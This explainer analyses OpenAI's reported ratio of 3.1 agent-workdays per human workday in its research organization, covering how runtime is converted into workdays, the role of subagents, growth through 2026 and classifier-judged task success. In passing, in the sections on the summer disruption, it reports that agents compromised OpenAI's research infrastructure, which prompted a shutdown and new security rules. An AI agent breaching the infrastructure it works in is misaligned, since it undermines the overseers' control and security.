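# OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays in its research organization

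## What OpenAI reported in September 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that in mid-August, AI agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, added up over all the agents counted, regardless of what they produced.

The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which lists no individual author. The report also gives figures on spending, experiments and agents' success at the tasks people give them. In it, OpenAI declared that it had met a goal set the previous autumn, to build an "automated research intern".

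Such numbers attract interest because of the prospect of recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. If the process goes far enough, progress could become very fast, and most of it would happen out of public view. When Kevin Liu of OpenAI announced the data, he wrote that by default only a few leading laboratories will see RSI happen (post reproduced in Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). OpenAI gave much the same reason for publishing the data. It also conceded that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

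### Agents, subagents and inference

A person asks a chatbot something, the model answers, and the exchange is usually short. A coding agent is given a job, which may take much longer. For example, if a program crashes overnight, a researcher can ask an agent to find out why. The agent opens the files, runs the program, reads the error, changes a line and runs it again, and may repeat this many times before reporting back. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of usage data by OpenAI staff and two paid academic contractors, distinguishes agents, which can inspect files, run commands and change things on the user's behalf, from chatbots, which mostly converse.

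OpenAI first released its coding agent, Codex, in April 2025. The distinction between Codex and ChatGPT is not sharp. Johnston and colleagues found that about a fifth of ChatGPT's turns in one week of June 2026 used an external tool, while about two fifths of Codex's turns used none. "Coding" is also a loose label, since OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters use Codex too. By that June, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's workers generated with the two products.

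Agents can start other agents, called subagents. For example, a researcher might ask one agent to compare three versions of a training program, and that agent might assign each version to a subagent. A person's concurrency is the number of agents they have running at the same time. When OpenAI reports how many researchers reach a concurrency of four or more, it counts subagents as well as the agents people launch themselves. Because agents run simultaneously, their combined running time can exceed the time that has passed. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), users at the 99th percentile within the company regularly accumulated more than 60 agent-hours in a single day.

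Running these agents consumes inference, the computing work of using a trained model. Outside developers pay for it by the token, a small unit of text that models read and write. OpenAI applied those public prices to its own staff's usage and found that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Usage is very uneven, so a total for the whole organization may be a poor guide to the median researcher's usage.

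### What researchers at an AI laboratory do

Most of a researcher's job is testing ideas. Once someone has an idea, such as a different way of mixing the training data, researchers write the code to implement it and the evaluations to measure its effect. They get the experiment running on a large cluster of processors, watch it for faults, and try to interpret the results. If the idea works, they build it into the main training run of the next model. OpenAI calls the process labor-intensive and notes that a failure at any one step can delay the whole loop.

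Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, breaks this work down further in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The paper lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Run", for instance, includes watching a training run, catching and fixing problems as they emerge, and keeping the hardware working. Epoch AI modeled the list on O\*NET, a database that describes about a thousand American occupations task by task. It presented the list as a first attempt and asked for corrections.

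OpenAI sorted the tokens its coding agents produced under the six headings. In January 2026 the largest share went into code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Several teams at OpenAI had held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Consistent with the growth in technical help, attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

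If tokens are a fair guide, the agent time behind the 3.1 ratio went mostly into building, running and repairing things. This fits OpenAI's account that people still choose what to work on, pick which results to follow up, and make the final decision on scaling, pausing or releasing a system.

### The automated research intern

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the goal in a livestream in October 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him as calling it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In his written recap, Altman warned that "We may totally fail at this goal" and said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the processors on which AI models run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, appeared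 beside him in the livestream. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Pachocki as saying that the planned AI researcher is "not to be confused with a human who researches AI."

By the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI were already talking as if the first target were within reach. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

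In its September report, OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Two of the conditions narrow the claim considerably. In a "well-defined" task, someone has already worked out what to do and roughly what success would look like, which is often the hard part of research. "Under human direction" allows people to intervene along the way. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. The definition does not include the hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Altman's recap.

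OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements" but named no single test or pass mark that decided it. Gear Live (2026) advised readers to treat the claim as they would any company's grading of its own work. That caution seems right, though it isn't evidence that the claim is wrong. OpenAI did publish success rates by task length, which had generally risen between January and July. Whether a system with those rates counts as an intern depends on the definition, which OpenAI chose.

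OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward its March 2028 target, an automated AI researcher. The company describes a system that would work under human supervision to advance deep learning (the technique behind current AI models) and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions). According to the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), the researcher would differ from the intern in that it could set its own questions and run experiments with less human input.

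### The figure and its stated limits

The sentence that made the news is short. As of mid-August, and in terms of a standard eight-hour workday, OpenAI put the total for its research organization at "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor." The sentences before it make clear what the comparison is. Before June 2026, total agent runtime across the research organization was still below total human labor, so the ratio was below 1. In about two and a half months it passed 1 and reached 3.1. (It kept rising: The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives 5.7 for October, from OpenAI's follow-up report.)

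The word "effort" is a poor fit because OpenAI added up runtime, the time for which agent sessions count as running. An agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much runtime as one that spends six hours on a discovery. "In total" means that the 3.1 is a sum over the whole research organization, including heavy and light users, so it does not show that a typical researcher has three agents at work.

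A short appendix on methods describes two limits of the data. The first is that OpenAI counts every member of its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide other support. If managers and support staff use agents less than the people who write code all day, the ratio among those who code is higher than 3.1, but OpenAI gave no breakdown that would show this.

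The other limit is that the metrics cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents, because the tools change faster than OpenAI's tracking of them. Taken alone, this would make 3.1 an undercount, since missing sessions lower the count of agent-workdays but not human workdays. If tracking improved between spring and August, some of the apparent growth would come from better tracking. OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary.

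The mid-August snapshot also came at an unusual time. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and brought it back under heavy restrictions. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August it added further security rules for GPT-6 Astra, its newest model. OpenAI did not connect any of this to the agent-workday ratio. The disruption could have lowered the ratio by leaving agents fewer training runs to monitor, or raised it by giving them more broken workflows to repair.

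The most important caveat is a warning near the top of OpenAI's report. AI research has many potential bottlenecks, the company wrote, "so the overall pace of progress likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics." It named two. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will fill more of the researchers' time and limit the overall pace. Experiments also need computing power, which adding agents does not provide. OpenAI added that its findings fit a broad impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". It did not quantify that acceleration in September, and the 3.1 figure does not measure it.

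### How the press read it

Kahn's article opened by saying that OpenAI's agents now produce "more than three days of research output" for every day its human researchers work. Kahn quotes OpenAI's sentence correctly a few paragraphs later, but that sentence describes runtime rather than output. A reader of the opening could easily conclude that research at OpenAI had become three times faster, which nothing in the report supports. The article also overstates a smaller point by saying that several teams gave up their office hours, when OpenAI reported only one.

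Other outlets pointed out the problem within days. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* for the technology site eWeek, warned that the figure measures aggregate runtime, though it may sound like three additional researchers for every human one. Popular AI explicitly rejected the "three times faster" reading with an example in which four agents accumulate about 25 hours of runtime during one researcher's day. The runtime would be the same whether the agents delivered five useful implementations of experiments, delivered three useful ones and two dead ends, or spent much of the time retrying failures.

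Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* stayed close to the literal meaning, reporting that agents put in more work-hours than the human researchers. In contrast to Kahn, Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, used a headline that describes the intern as carrying out "menial tasks". That description is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes work that would take a skilled researcher several days, although the growth in troubleshooting and monitoring runs partly supports it.

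OpenAI's own finance chief also repeated the figure without its full context. Two days after the report, Friar (2026) used it in *The Work Now Within Reach*, an essay on the business, under a heading about how more work becomes worth doing. Friar kept the point that people set the priorities and judge the results, but left out the warning that progress would probably not keep pace with the metrics.

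## How running time is converted into workdays

OpenAI published the ratio of 3.1 without a formula, but its wording implies one. The total running time of all agent sessions, in hours, divided by eight gives the number of agent-workdays. Dividing that by the number of days that people in the research organization worked over the same period gives the ratio.

### The formula

Written as an equation, the agent-workday ratio R is

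R = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) ÷ 8 ÷ W

Here t₁ to tₙ are the agent runtimes, in hours, of the n sessions in the period. The 8 comes from what OpenAI called "a standard 8 hour workday". The source line in Friar's essay has "Stanford 8-hour workday", presumably a slip. W is the number of human workdays in the same period.

Suppose a team of ten people works for one day, so the number of human workdays, W, is 10. One person runs five agents around the clock, which adds 120 hours. Three others each run four agents for eight hours, which adds 96. The remaining six run agents for a total of 32 hours, a little over five hours each. The total is 248 hours, or 31 eight-hour agent-workdays. The team's ratio is therefore 3.1, even though six of its ten members each have a personal ratio of about 0.67.

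A ratio of 3.1 means 24.8 agent-hours for every human workday, a conversion Jungco also gives. Either about 1.03 agents running day and night or 3.1 agents running only during an eight-hour workday would accumulate that much in a day.

The ratio therefore depends heavily on the choice of eight hours. If every researcher had one agent that never stopped, the ratio would be exactly 3, even though nobody ever ran two agents at once. If OpenAI had defined an agent's day as 24 hours, on the grounds that agents don't sleep, it would have reported a ratio of 1.03. Eight hours is a reasonable choice for a comparison with human labor, but it makes a ratio of 3 weaker evidence that people manage teams of agents than it sounds. Evidence for that has to come from OpenAI's separate figures on how many agents people run at once.

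### When an agent counts as running

An agent's running time includes generating text and waiting for a program to finish, a test to run on the cluster, or its user to answer a question. OpenAI's September report has no rule for how much of the waiting to include. If 40% of the runtime behind the ratio of 3.1 was spent waiting for training jobs or tools, counting only active time would reduce the ratio to 1.86 (3.1 × 0.6).

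It may be reasonable to count the time agents spend waiting, since W also includes lunch, meetings and the time people spend waiting for programs to finish. If people are active for 80% of an eight-hour day and agents for 60% of their runtime, the ratio of active agent hours to active human hours is 14.88 ÷ 6.4, or about 2.3. However, a researcher waiting for an experiment can think about what the result might mean, while an agent waiting for a tool to return usually does nothing.

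The August figure probably includes waiting time, since OpenAI described no adjustment to remove it. But OpenAI switches from "runtime" to "effort" within one passage, which could mean the figure already excludes waiting. Mink's phrase in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, "workdays of runtime", is safer.

OpenAI had published a more exact definition in June, in its study of Codex. Johnston and colleagues measured hours of agent turns, where a turn is the work an agent does in response to one message. They added up the time each request took to produce a completed response. They included gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses but dropped longer ones, because the agent is then often paused or waiting for its user. They also excluded non-interactive turns, such as those in a batch script. When turns overlapped, they counted each in full.

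The 30-minute limit is a sensible way to remove forgotten agents, but it works less well for research, where many jobs are slow. If an agent runs ten tests and waits 29 minutes for each, the rule adds 290 minutes of waiting to its runtime, but it adds none if each test takes 31 minutes.

Monitoring is even harder to convert into workdays. An agent might watch a ten-hour training run and check the log every 20 minutes. No gap reaches 30 minutes, so all ten hours count as runtime, or 1.25 agent-workdays, even if the model spends only a few minutes generating text. Another agent might start the same run, wait for a signal that it has finished, and then read the log once. Its runtime would be close to zero. Because agents were doing so much monitoring by August, the way these cases are counted could change the 3.1 figure considerably.

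OpenAI may have used the same rule in September. Johnston and colleagues thank a Kevin Liu for advice on the data infrastructure behind their study, and if he is the Kevin Liu who announced the September figures, the two quite likely share a method. But the September report does not mention the 30-minute limit or the exclusion of batch scripts. If researchers start many agents by script, that exclusion alone could change the figures substantially.

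The Codex study also reports agent hours per employee. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours, or 0.31 agent-workdays. An employee at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours, or 8.9 agent-workdays, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

The June figure of 0.31 and the August figure of 3.1 don't show that the ratio grew tenfold over the summer. The June figure is a median for staff throughout the company who used Codex that day, while the August figure comes from a total for the research organization.

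### Human hours, leave and weekends

To measure human workdays, OpenAI could count the days people worked, or count their hours and divide by eight. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives the ratio as 3.1 agent-workdays "for every eight hours of human labor", which implies a count of hours. OpenAI's reference to a standard workday fits that reading. But counting hours requires a record of when researchers work, and OpenAI mentioned none. It may have multiplied the number of staff by the number of working days, in which case a ten-hour day counts as one workday, the same as an eight-hour day.

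The figure is from mid-August, when many people take holidays. If W includes people on leave, it overstates the human work done, and the ratio is too low.

Weekends are harder to account for because agents can run while nobody is at work. OpenAI might have divided seven days of agent runtime by five human workdays, or counted only weekdays for both. If some researchers work on Saturdays, dividing by five workdays undercounts human labor.

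The table below shows how several of these choices, and the incomplete tracking that OpenAI acknowledged, would affect the ratio. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, since the September report gives no values for them.

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People work ten hours a day, and W counts days | 24.8 ÷ 10 | 2.48 agent-hours per human hour |
| People work six days a week, and W counts five | 3.1 × 5 ÷ 6 | 2.58 agent-workdays per day worked |
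| A tenth of staff are on leave, and W includes them | 3.1 ÷ 0.9 | 3.44 agent-workdays per day worked |
| OpenAI's logs cover 80% of agent runtime | 3.1 ÷ 0.8 | 3.88 agent-workdays per human workday |
| Agents run all week, and W counts five days | 24.8 × 5 ÷ 168 | 0.74 agents running at any moment, per person |

The last row expresses the same 3.1 ratio in another way. Five workdays at 24.8 agent-hours each make 124 agent-hours per person, spread over the 168 hours in a week. On average, OpenAI would therefore have fewer than one agent running for each member of its research organization.

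Some of these effects compound. With ten-hour human days and 40% of runtime spent waiting, the ratio of active agent time to human time falls from 3.1 to 1.49. With eight-hour days, active agent time would fall below human time only if waiting took up more than two thirds of runtime. So it seems fairly safe to conclude that agents at OpenAI now run for longer in total than its researchers work, but the factor of three is much less certain.

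The choice of divisor also affects comparisons between reports. According to The Rundown AI, the October figure of 5.7 is average daily runtime per researcher, whereas the August figure of 3.1 is per workday of human labor. The two are comparable if "daily" means working days and few people are away. If it means all seven days of the week, each researcher's agents run for 39.9 agent-workdays a week, or about 8 for each of five human workdays, and the increase since August would be considerably larger than it looks.

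### Whether the ratio includes subagents

The researcher in the earlier example asks an agent to compare three versions of a training program. The agent starts three subagents, each of which runs for two hours, and waits for them to finish. Counting all four sessions gives eight agent-hours, or one agent-workday, in two hours of clock time. Excluding the first agent's waiting time gives six agent-hours, or 0.75 of an agent-workday. Counting only the agent that the researcher launched gives two agent-hours, or 0.25 of an agent-workday, a quarter of the first total.

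OpenAI's September report gives the 3.1 ratio in a paragraph that doesn't indicate which agents OpenAI counted. It mentions subagents only in the next paragraph, in connection with concurrency. Jungco nevertheless reports, citing another outlet, MLQ, that the ratio also covers "downstream subagents".

The total plausibly includes subagents' running time, since OpenAI can evidently track subagents and "total agent runtime" would be an odd name for a sum that left them out. But this is an inference from the wording. The Codex study doesn't settle the question, because Johnston and colleagues credited each user with the turns "they initiate", which might or might not include a turn that one agent starts on another's behalf.

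If subagents do count, the ratio can rise just because the software divides up work differently. One agent making the three comparisons in sequence would need six hours. With subagents, the job would take two hours, but the total would rise to eight agent-hours because the first agent's waiting would also count. A version of Codex that delegated more readily could have this effect throughout the organization, even if researchers' requests stayed the same.

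### Faster models and stuck agents

Runtime is an especially poor measure of AI's contribution when models change speed. Suppose a researcher's agents complete 31 tasks a day at 48 minutes each, for a total of 24.8 hours and a ratio of 3.1. If a new model does each task equally well in 24 minutes, the agents complete the same 31 tasks in 12.4 hours. The ratio halves to 1.55, even though the agents have done the same work.

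Now suppose that another agent gets stuck that evening and retries a failing command for 14 hours. Total runtime rises to 26.4 hours and the ratio to 3.3, higher than before the better model arrived, but the researcher still has the same 31 finished tasks.

Server speed also affects the total, even if the model stays the same. The measure in the Codex study is a sum of response times, so crowded servers would lengthen every turn and faster processors would shorten them. The study's 30-minute limit removes the waiting time of an agent that hangs silently, but not the time added by a stuck agent that retries every few minutes.

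Researchers with faster agents would probably give them more to do. If they assign twice as many tasks, the ratio returns to 3.1 while the number of completed tasks doubles. If they assign three times as many, the ratio rises to 4.65. The same ratio can therefore represent very different amounts of work, depending on how fast the current model is, which makes comparisons across model releases unreliable. A count of finished tasks would help separate these cases.

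### Person-months and full-time equivalents

Units of human labor have a similar fault, since a programmer who finishes a job in half the usual time also logs half the hours. Organizations use these units anyway because time is easy to record and budgets depend on it. For example, planners measure the size of a project in person-months, so a project that takes four people six months is 24 person-months.

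The full-time equivalent (FTE) serves a similar purpose in staffing. Two people who each work half the normal hours count as one FTE. The OECD's Frascati Manual, which governments follow when compiling research statistics, defines the FTE of research staff as the hours they actually spend on research and development divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period.

OpenAI's calculation has much the same form as a full-time equivalent (FTE) calculation, with agent runtime in place of hours worked. On this reading, a research organization of 1,000 people with a ratio of 3.1 would have agents equivalent to 3,100 full-time staff. The arithmetic is correct, but an FTE is informative only if an hour from one worker is roughly comparable to an hour from another. Among people hired for the same job, this assumption is crude but tolerable, partly because employers interview candidates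 and don't keep paying people who spend their hours unproductively.

Agent hours at OpenAI face much weaker checks of this kind. Johnston and colleagues describe additional usage there as cheap, and the company does not limit how much its staff can use. A researcher who is unsure whether ten more agents would help can start them and find out. This may well be a good way to do research, but it means the hours are weak evidence that anyone expected much from them. Agent hours also have no natural ceiling, whereas an employee cannot work more than 24 hours in a day. The agents of a single heavy user already run for three times that.

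Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the classic objection to such units, even for human labor, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He accepted that a project's cost varies with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but argued that its progress does not, because people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide up a task without having to communicate with each other. Some tasks, such as carrying a pregnancy, cannot be divided at all. Others can be divided but require coordination, which grows quickly with the number of workers. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, four workers form six pairs and eight form 28.

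The same number of agent-workdays can be more or less useful depending on the task and how the running time is divided among agents. One agent running for 24 hours and 48 agents running for half an hour each both count as three agent-workdays. The 48 short sessions are clearly better for testing 48 independent settings of a program, since the results arrive within half an hour. But they may be nearly useless for tracking down a fault when each attempt depends on what the last one revealed.

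Brooks argued that adding programmers slows a project down partly because experienced colleagues have to stop and train them. This applies less to agents, since a new agent can read the project's files in minutes. But someone still has to compare what all the agents did and decide what to do next, and at OpenAI that is usually a person.

The agent-workday is a poor unit of cost, whereas Brooks considered the person-month a fair one. An hour in which an agent generates text continuously uses far more inference than an hour in which it checks a training log three times, but both add one hour to the total.

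## Why the ratio rose during 2026

The agent-workday ratio rose from below 1 before June 2026 to 3.1 in mid-August and an average of 5.7 in October. OpenAI published the October data on 18 November in a follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Over the same months, the value of the agents' usage at API list prices rose faster than their runtime.

The table below shows both series. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, read the approximate dollar values for April and June from OpenAI's chart. The June ratio is inferred from OpenAI's statement that agent runtime was below human labor before that month.

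| Period in 2026 | Agent-workdays per human workday | Median usage per researcher per day | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | below 1 | about $50 | – |
| June | probably around 1 | about $150 | – |
| Mid-August | 3.1 | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| October | 5.7 | about $2,400 | about $23,000 |

### The elevenfold increase

The Rundown AI describes the October average of 5.7 as an elevenfold increase but gives no starting date. Dividing by 11 gives a starting value of about 0.52, or roughly four agent-hours per researcher per day. The ratio was below 1 before June, so the starting date probably falls between January and May.

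March is the best guess for the baseline month, because OpenAI's November report starts its figures on agents' success rates in March. January is less likely, because the ratio would then have less than doubled by the end of May, while researchers' use of agents was growing many times over by other measures.

If the March figure is right, the ratio doubled about every two months between March and October. From mid-August to October it rose by 84%, a doubling time of about ten weeks. Growth may have slowed a little in the autumn, but this is based on three data points, one of which is a guess.

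The August and October figures may also use different definitions. It is unclear whether "daily" means per working day, and "researcher", which in September meant any member of the research organization, may no longer mean that.

A change in who was counted is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 3.1 to 5.7. If OpenAI had started leaving out people who ran no agents, they would have had to make up 46% of its research organization to account for the full rise, and nearly everyone there uses agents. If they made up 5%, the October figure on the old definition would be 5.4.

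OpenAI may also have changed which tools it counts. In July it launched ChatGPT Work, which it said at a forum event extends Codex's abilities to work across apps and files. If the October average includes these sessions and the August ratio does not, some of the increase comes from counting more tools. The effect is probably small for researchers, since most of their agent use involves code and experiments. It seems reasonable to treat 3.1 and 5.7 as one series unless the exact size of the increase matters.

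### More users, longer hours and more agents at once

Agent-hours per researcher are the product of three factors: the share of researchers who use agents, the hours per day that a user has at least one agent running, and the average number of agents running during those hours. OpenAI has not published all three, but an example shows how they could together produce an elevenfold increase.

Suppose that in the spring, 80% of researchers used agents, each user had at least one running for four hours a day, and an average of 1.3 ran at once during those hours. That gives 4.2 agent-hours per researcher per day, or 0.52 agent-workdays. If by October 98% used agents, for 12 hours a day with an average of 3.9 running at once, the result would be 45.9 agent-hours, or 5.7 agent-workdays. The share of researchers using agents would have grown by a factor of about 1.2, while the hours of use and the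 number of agents running at once would each have tripled.

Wider adoption of Codex can have made only a limited contribution to the rise. According to The Next Web, nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025. That increase would multiply usage by less than 2.5, and most of it probably came before the ratio began rising quickly. Johnston and colleagues found that technical staff adopted Codex earlier than others, and that almost all active OpenAI workers were already using it each week by June, which left very few new users to add after that.

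Existing users became much more active. In its account of how agents are changing work at the company, OpenAI reported that the median number of output tokens among active users in its research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. This was the largest rise of any department, compared with 32 times for customer support, 27 for engineering and 13 for legal. The research increase amounts to a doubling about every five weeks, well before the steepest part of the rise in runtime.

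OpenAI's concurrency data is the best evidence of how many agents were running at once. In September, OpenAI reported that a growing number of its researchers were running four or more agents at once. The Rundown AI reports that in October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four. Johnston and colleagues found in June that a little over 10% of Codex users had three or more agents running at some point in a week. The thresholds differ, but OpenAI's researchers clearly run far more agents at once than the typical Codex user.

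However, a daily peak is a weak measure of how much agents run. If an agent starts three subagents and all four finish in ten minutes, the researcher has a peak of four but only 40 minutes of runtime, or 0.08 agent-workdays. The October finding also uses an average of peaks, so a researcher whose daily peaks alternate between one and seven qualifies despite running no more than one agent at a time on half of those days.

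The runtime average is firmer evidence that agents work in parallel. In October it was 45.6 agent-hours per researcher per day, which would take nearly two agents running around the clock, or more if they sometimes stopped. In August, a single agent per researcher running around the clock would almost have reached the average.

The evidence that individual sessions have become longer is less direct. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating more long tasks, and the growth in monitoring also suggests longer sessions. Outside the company, Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request equivalent to more than eight hours of skilled human work rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But an agent may finish eight hours of human work in one hour, so larger requests don't necessarily mean proportionally longer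 sessions.

Reusable instructions probably also add to the runtime. Codex users can save the steps of a complex workflow as a "skill" and share it, and 26.6% of users in the Codex study used skills. Once a team has written one for checking a failed experiment, for example, anyone on the team can start that long procedure with a short request.

Almost all of the growth since June comes from heavier use by people who already used agents. The data do not show how much of it is due to longer hours and how much to parallel agents. OpenAI has also not published a separate count of subagents, so it is impossible to tell how many of the additional agents researchers started themselves.

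Part of the increase could also come from pressure to be seen using AI. The Next Web notes that Meta introduced a leaderboard in April that ranks teams by how many tokens they use. When people are visibly measured by their usage, they have a reason to start agents they don't need.

### The median researcher and the heaviest users

Measured in dollars, a researcher at the 90th percentile used nearly 12 times as much inference as the median researcher in August. OpenAI has not published the median researcher's runtime.

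These two values set a lower limit on the average. In a group of 100 researchers, the ten heaviest users each used at least $7,000 a day, and the next 40 at least $600. Even if the other 50 used nothing, the average would be $940, or 1.57 times the $600 median. If runtime were distributed like spending and averaged 3.1 agent-workdays, the median researcher would have at most 2.0.

The true average was probably well above that limit. If the top ten averaged $12,000, the next 40 averaged $2,000 and the remaining 50 averaged $250, the group's average would be $2,125, about 3.5 times the median. A ratio of 3.1 would then correspond to a median runtime of only 0.9 agent-workdays, meaning the typical researcher's agents would run for slightly less time than the researcher works.

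Runtime is probably less unequal than spending, because heavy users may also choose more expensive models or keep their agents generating text for more of each hour. The median runtime in August could therefore have been higher than calculated here.

By October the relative gap had narrowed slightly. The median had risen fourfold since August, to about $2,400, while the 90th percentile had risen 3.3-fold, to about $23,000, or 9.6 times the median. So a few heavy users cannot account for all the growth. The concurrency data support this, since a group of more than two thirds of researchers must include many with ordinary usage.

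### Epoch AI's estimate of monthly doubling

Emberson and Yafah Edelman estimated the recent growth of researchers' usage, valued at API prices, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. They used breakpoint fits. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A breakpoint fit joins several straight lines and estimates the dates at which the slope changes. The slope of the last line gives the current growth rate, unaffected by slower growth earlier in the year.

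The disadvantage is that the last line may rest on only a few weeks of data, and the median did not rise smoothly. In Willison's reading of OpenAI's chart, it stayed between about $150 and $165 from June into July, then climbed steeply to around $600. The choice of breakpoint therefore has a large effect on the estimated growth rate. The median doubled about every five weeks when measured from early June to mid-August, but in two to three weeks when measured only from late July. A rate of one doubling a month is close to the first figure and much slower than the second.

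Later data nevertheless supported the estimate. It appeared on 5 October, according to Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use*, more than six weeks before OpenAI published its October figures. The median rose from just over $600 in mid-August to about $2,400 in October, doubling twice in about two months, as the estimate implied.

Growth at this rate cannot last long. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the median researcher's usage to almost $10 million a day.

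The agent-workday ratio also took more than two months to double, rather than one. Between August and October, median usage in dollars grew about 2.2 times as much as average runtime, and usage at the 90th percentile grew about 1.8 times as much. Unless runtime became much more evenly distributed, an hour of agent time cost nearly twice as much at list prices in October as in August.

### New models and changes in efficiency

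One likely reason for the higher value per hour is that researchers switched to larger models. Ted Sanders of OpenAI wrote, in a post that Willison reproduced in October, that the company's bigger models generally perform better and cost more per token. Moving the same tasks from a smaller model to one in the Astra class, the largest, would therefore use more dollars' worth of inference, even with the same number of tokens and hours.

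Willison suspected that a new model also caused the sudden rise in late July, when OpenAI's staff might have gained access to what became GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the model was released publicly on 3 September, three days before OpenAI's first report. The timing is plausible, since companies often let staff use a model for some weeks before customers get it.

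OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra caused the increase. The median also kept rising through August, which is some evidence against this explanation, because the security rules of 7 August might have interrupted an increase caused by Astra. Researchers may still have had access to Astra in the higher-security environments that the rules required, or they may have used other models more.

A better model can raise runtime as well as cost, because researchers have reason to give agents more tasks once agents can handle ones that used to fail. A higher price per token raises spending but doesn't affect the ratio, so runtime is a better guide than spending to how much agents were running.

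On 10 September, OpenAI also began to reverse an earlier change to the efficiency of its systems. If that change had reduced the tokens agents used for each task, reversing it would have raised usage measured at list prices even if researchers delegated the same work. The reversal began between the August and October measurements, so it could account for some of the fourfold rise in the median. It could also have lengthened sessions, if agents took longer to generate the extra tokens.

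### The summer restrictions on training

Usage rose steeply while OpenAI was restricting its own research. After its training service was shut down on 20 July, the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows under the new security rules. Some work resumed under stronger controls and some remained paused. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the processor time for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

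The next round of restrictions, on 7 August, moved computing power to other work instead of leaving it idle. OpenAI reported that the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the processors in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth. The total number of processors in use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI considered this pattern consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to models that the new rules did not cover, and colleagues' anecdotes also suggested this.

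This helps explain how the ratio could reach 3.1 during the restrictions. As long as experiments continue on other models, researchers still need agents to write the code, watch the runs and find faults. Rebuilding the workflows may also have contributed to the rise in late July, since agents were probably well suited to that work.

The data do not show that processors freed from training went to the agents. OpenAI's comparison covers only reinforcement learning, whereas coding agents run on inference compute, and the second shift appears in only one week of data. A new model arrived, workflows were rebuilt and the restrictions took effect all within a few weeks, so their separate effects on the August ratio cannot be estimated from the published figures.

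## How much finished work an agent-workday contains

Agents' running time produces finished work only when they complete the tasks researchers give them, which they did more often as 2026 went on. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's November report. The unassisted success rate, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours.

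The hours in these figures are human-time estimates: how long a skilled person would need for the task, not how long the agent runs.

### How OpenAI judges a delegated task

OpenAI used an AI system it calls an agentic classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded. Researchers now run so many sessions that asking them about each one would have been slow. In its September analysis, OpenAI sorted the tasks into bands by estimated human time and dropped those whose outcome was uncertain. Its trend graph also left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

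Even if a classifier mistakes failures for successes as often as it mistakes successes for failures, the errors don't cancel out when most tasks fail, because there are more failures to misjudge. Suppose, for illustration, that it misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures. If agents truly succeeded at 3.75% of long tasks, the classifier would correctly pass 3.4% of those tasks and wrongly pass another 9.6%, for a reported rate of 13%. A true rate of 31.25% would be reported as 35%. The reported rise from 13% to 35%, which is less than threefold, would then correspond to a more than eightfold rise in the true rate.

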